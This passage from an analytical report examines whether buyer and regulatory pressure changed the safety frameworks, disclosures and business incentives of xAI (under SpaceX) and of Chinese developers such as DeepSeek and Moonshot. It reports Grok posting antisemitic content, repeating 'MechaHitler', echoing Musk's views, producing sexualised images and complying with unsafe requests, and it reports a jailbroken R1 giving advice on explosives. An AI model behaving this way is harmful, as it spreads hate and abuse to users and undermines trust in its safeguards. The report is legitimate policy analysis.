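|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Published a draft framework |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Published Grok's standing instructions, but missed its deadline for a new framework |
| July 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts, after which GSA's deal collapsed and Microsoft held back Grok 4 | Apologised, changed the instructions and released Grok 4 without a model card |
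| 20 August 2025 | GSA was considering Grok, and EU duties for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August | Published a new framework and a card for Grok 4 |
| 31 December 2025 | California's SB 53 took effect the next day | Published a framework written to comply with it |
| January 2026 | Apple's warning, two national blocks and several investigations | Limited Grok's image tools |
| 30 June 2026 | EU regulators would gain enforcement powers on 2 August | Published a framework based on the EU's code of practice |

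In July 2025, xAI quickly changed Grok 4's standing instructions to address two faults that appeared after the model's release, and it published the details. When users asked for its surname, the model had searched the internet, found a joke about "MechaHitler" and repeated it. When they asked for its opinion, it had sometimes looked up Elon Musk's. Changing the instructions takes effect at once but does not retrain the model.

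Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published the model card six weeks after releasing the model. It published the cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 on the days it released them, but Hickok found little in the cards about how xAI had reduced bias.

xAI's August framework (2025) applied to current models and included numerical limits. One limit was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. In December, xAI (2025) renamed the document and stated that it complied with California's law.

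The latest version, from xAI (2026), is broader, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. xAI promises to assess these risks fully at least once a year and to release a model publicly only after evaluating it. However, the sections on weapons and loss of control contain no numerical limit. xAI will go ahead if it judges the risk "acceptable", and outsiders cannot tell from those sections which test result would stop a release.

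xAI also wrote that "our models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests", even without special safety training. Four months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported GSA's finding that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when it lacked outside protections. The framework does not mention that finding. Two of the three safeguards it lists for malicious use, standing instructions and filters, are protections that a customer's own setup might lack.

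xAI responded more directly to what buyers usually check. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a set of controls for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and supports it with a SOC 2 Type II report. Both could help it sell to the Pentagon or a bank, though neither tests Grok's behaviour.

A framework also depends on the staff who carry it out. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. In March 2026, after many departures from xAI, Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). A former engineer alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok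 safety concerns*). If the allegation is true, it would matter more than another framework, because outsiders depend on employees to report problems that a company doesn't publish.

### What SpaceX tells investors about Grok

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) said that two Grok features, the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode, carried heightened risks. It warned that they could produce explicit or exploitative images, lead to lawsuits and make Grok harder to sell in some countries or through some partners. It also warned that Apple or Google could remove the company's apps from their app stores.

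SpaceX disclosed investigations and proposed class actions over sexualised images of adults and children. It said that regulators could cut off its access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", probably referring at least to the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt* (2026) points out that such disclosures also help protect a company from lawsuits. Even so, this one shows that SpaceX recognised the commercial danger and still offered both modes five months after the scandal.

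SpaceX expects to lose money on lawsuits, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the loss is due to Grok. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, links more than $500 million in reserves to Grok's explicit images. In August SpaceX reported $354 million in probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) lists privacy and patent disputes alongside the Grok cases, so neither figure is an estimate of what the images alone will cost. Even the larger figure is only about 1% of the $51.3 billion in cash that SpaceX held at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

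Investors have little direct control. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale. SOC Investment Group, whose letter Bloomberg Government reported, raised the accounting question of whether the staff departures had reduced xAI's value. An investor could ask the same about an unsafe product.

### Where xAI's revenue comes from

SpaceX doesn't report Grok's sales separately. Its AI segment also includes the social network X and the computing power it leases to other companies.

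| Period | AI segment revenue | Known sources | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | $1.84 billion from advertising, $1.36 billion from subscriptions, data licensing and other services | $6.36 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $0.82 billion | Advertising, subscriptions and data licensing | $2.47 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion from cloud agreements | $1.26 billion |
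| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Computing leases, Grok, X and the coding company Cursor | – |

The totals for 2025 and early 2026 come from SpaceX. The 2025 split comes from an unofficial *Financial Review* (2026), whose figures add up to the official total. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) is the source for the second quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* is the source for the loss. The third-quarter figure comes from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

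In the first quarter of 2026, which included the height of the image scandal, subscription revenue from Grok and X was $177 million higher than a year earlier. Some of that growth may have come from xAI's decision to limit the image tools on X to paying users. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million, which SpaceX attributed to rebuilding its advertising system. Advertisers may also have left because of the images, but the accounts don't separate the two causes.

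Since then, the business has come to depend on renting out computers. One unnamed customer supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web infers that it was Anthropic. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reports that Anthropic's agreement is worth $1.25 billion a month and Google's $920 million. Three full months of both would bring in $6.5 billion, or 86% of the AI segment's revenue from July to September. The actual share may have been lower if either customer was not yet paying the full rate.

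A business that stops using Grok because of its safety record would therefore hurt SpaceX very little. If such buyers had provided 10% of the AI segment's non-advertising revenue in 2025, losing them all would have cost about $136 million, roughly what the segment spent on research and development every ten days. Anthropic has far more bargaining power over SpaceX than any government agency that buys Grok, but it needs the computers it is paying for, so refusing to pay would also slow its own work.

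### What the Chinese developers have published

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with little information about its safety. Reviewers at *Nature* asked for more when DeepSeek submitted its paper on the model. The version published that September included results from public and internal safety tests, including tests in several languages and tests with jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that the model itself was moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the filters on DeepSeek's own service made it much safer. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give practical advice on making explosives, and that others could remove the model's safeguards through further training.

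This is one of the few disclosures with a known cause, and scientific reviewers requested it, not customers. It also helps explain why DeepSeek's assessment was more favorable than CAISI's, since DeepSeek compared R1 with an older American model, while CAISI compared a later version of R1 with newer American models.

Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 included red-teaming tests of whether the model refused harmful requests, on subjects including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. The tests did not measure how much Kimi could help someone who got past the refusals. They compared Kimi with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a foreign buyer could use them to choose between Chinese models but not to compare Kimi with Claude or Grok.

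In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of free models that label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Any company can run one alongside Qwen or a competitor's model, which is more useful to a deployer than a policy document. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The same reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than the other two Chinese developers in the index, and it was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. None of the three had published a full safety framework by June 2026, although Z.ai had promised one at Seoul when it signed the same commitments as xAI. The index does not cover Moonshot.

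### Pressure inside China

Since August 2023, developers that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. The standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The American bans on DeepSeek include no measurable requirement of this kind.

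But many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy or commercial secrets. A model could become better at avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square without becoming harder to hijack. The rules also exempt services not offered to the public in mainland China, so they give a developer less reason to protect people who download its weights abroad.

Another Chinese rule, which took effect on 1 September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated material. DeepSeek announced that day that it had added labels, and published an explanation of how it trains its models. The government's voluntary AI safety framework, updated the same month, goes further than the binding rules by covering loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

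Government customers also add some pressure. Chinese local governments began installing DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and Shenzhen's Futian district used them for 70 "AI employees" that handled documents and residents' requests. In October, national officials told government bodies to treat AI as an assistant, guard against invented answers and keep state secrets out of it. These instructions are more about how officials use a model than how a developer trains it.

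Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed industry safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them and to be more open about risks. An industry body can embarrass a company that breaks such a promise but cannot fine it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected China's regulations. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious risks entirely to government guidance.

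### What foreign customers are worth to them

The Chinese developers depend on foreign buyers to very different degrees, and their public figures are patchy.

- **DeepSeek** is privately owned and publishes no accounts. In March 2025 it calculated that one day's use would have earned it $562,027 if everyone had paid R1's full price. That would be about $205 million a year worldwide, but DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because most of its services were free.
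- **Moonshot** probably has the most to lose abroad. Chinese news outlets reported in February 2026 that its foreign revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue after it released Kimi K2.5.
- **Alibaba** earned about 13% of its revenue from international shopping in the year to March 2025. Its accounts don't show how much it earned from Qwen abroad.
- **Z.ai** earned about 191 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025, roughly 85% of it from installing models on customers' own systems, mostly in China.

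Z.ai and Moonshot sell to foreign software developers through companies in Singapore, and Alibaba offers Qwen from data centres there. These arrangements can reassure customers who don't want their data stored in China, but they do not satisfy a government that objects to Chinese control, because the parent companies remain Chinese. None of the three, nor DeepSeek, is known to have changed its ownership to win back a foreign buyer. DeepSeek's privacy changes for South Korea are the best-documented case of a Chinese developer altering its conduct to return to a foreign market. There is no comparable public case of one retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests more often because a foreign buyer had left.

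### Would the changes have come anyway?

Buyers, regulators and courts often act in the same month, so timing alone cannot show which of them caused a developer's change. Buyer pressure is a more likely cause if the change answers a buyer's particular complaint and developers that faced no such complaint did not make the same change.

xAI's image limits answer Apple's complaint closely, though regulators were making the same complaint. Its August 2025 documents are harder to explain. Microsoft was testing Grok 4 and GSA was deciding whether to sell it, so xAI had a commercial reason to publish a framework and a model card. But European duties had just begun, researchers at rival companies were criticising the missing card, and xAI's own deadline had passed in May. Any of these might have been enough.

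The law is a much better explanation for the later frameworks. xAI published its December version the day before California's law took effect. Its June version covers the same four dangers that the EU's code requires developers to assess, and cites the code as the basis for its list. OpenAI faced no comparable objections from government buyers, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for specific regulatory obligations, covers the same dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also published or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI would probably have written its later frameworks even if no agency had objected to Grok.

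Commercial ambition could have had a similar effect. A company preparing to sell shares, or hoping to win banks as customers, has a reason to look responsible even if it has lost no customers, though it also has a reason to release products faster.

Independent ratings show no sign that the pressure improved the developers' overall safety practices. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI and DeepSeek each fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Meta, which was under less pressure from buyers, rose from D to D+. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July comparison of four leading models by the research group FAR.AI, found the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 among the weaker ones.

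Small changes in the grades mean little, because between the two editions the institute added measures of safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined its panel. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence in its favour. The reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, almost four weeks before xAI's latest framework took effect, so the fall in xAI's grade is not evidence of whether that framework has changed how the company tests Grok.
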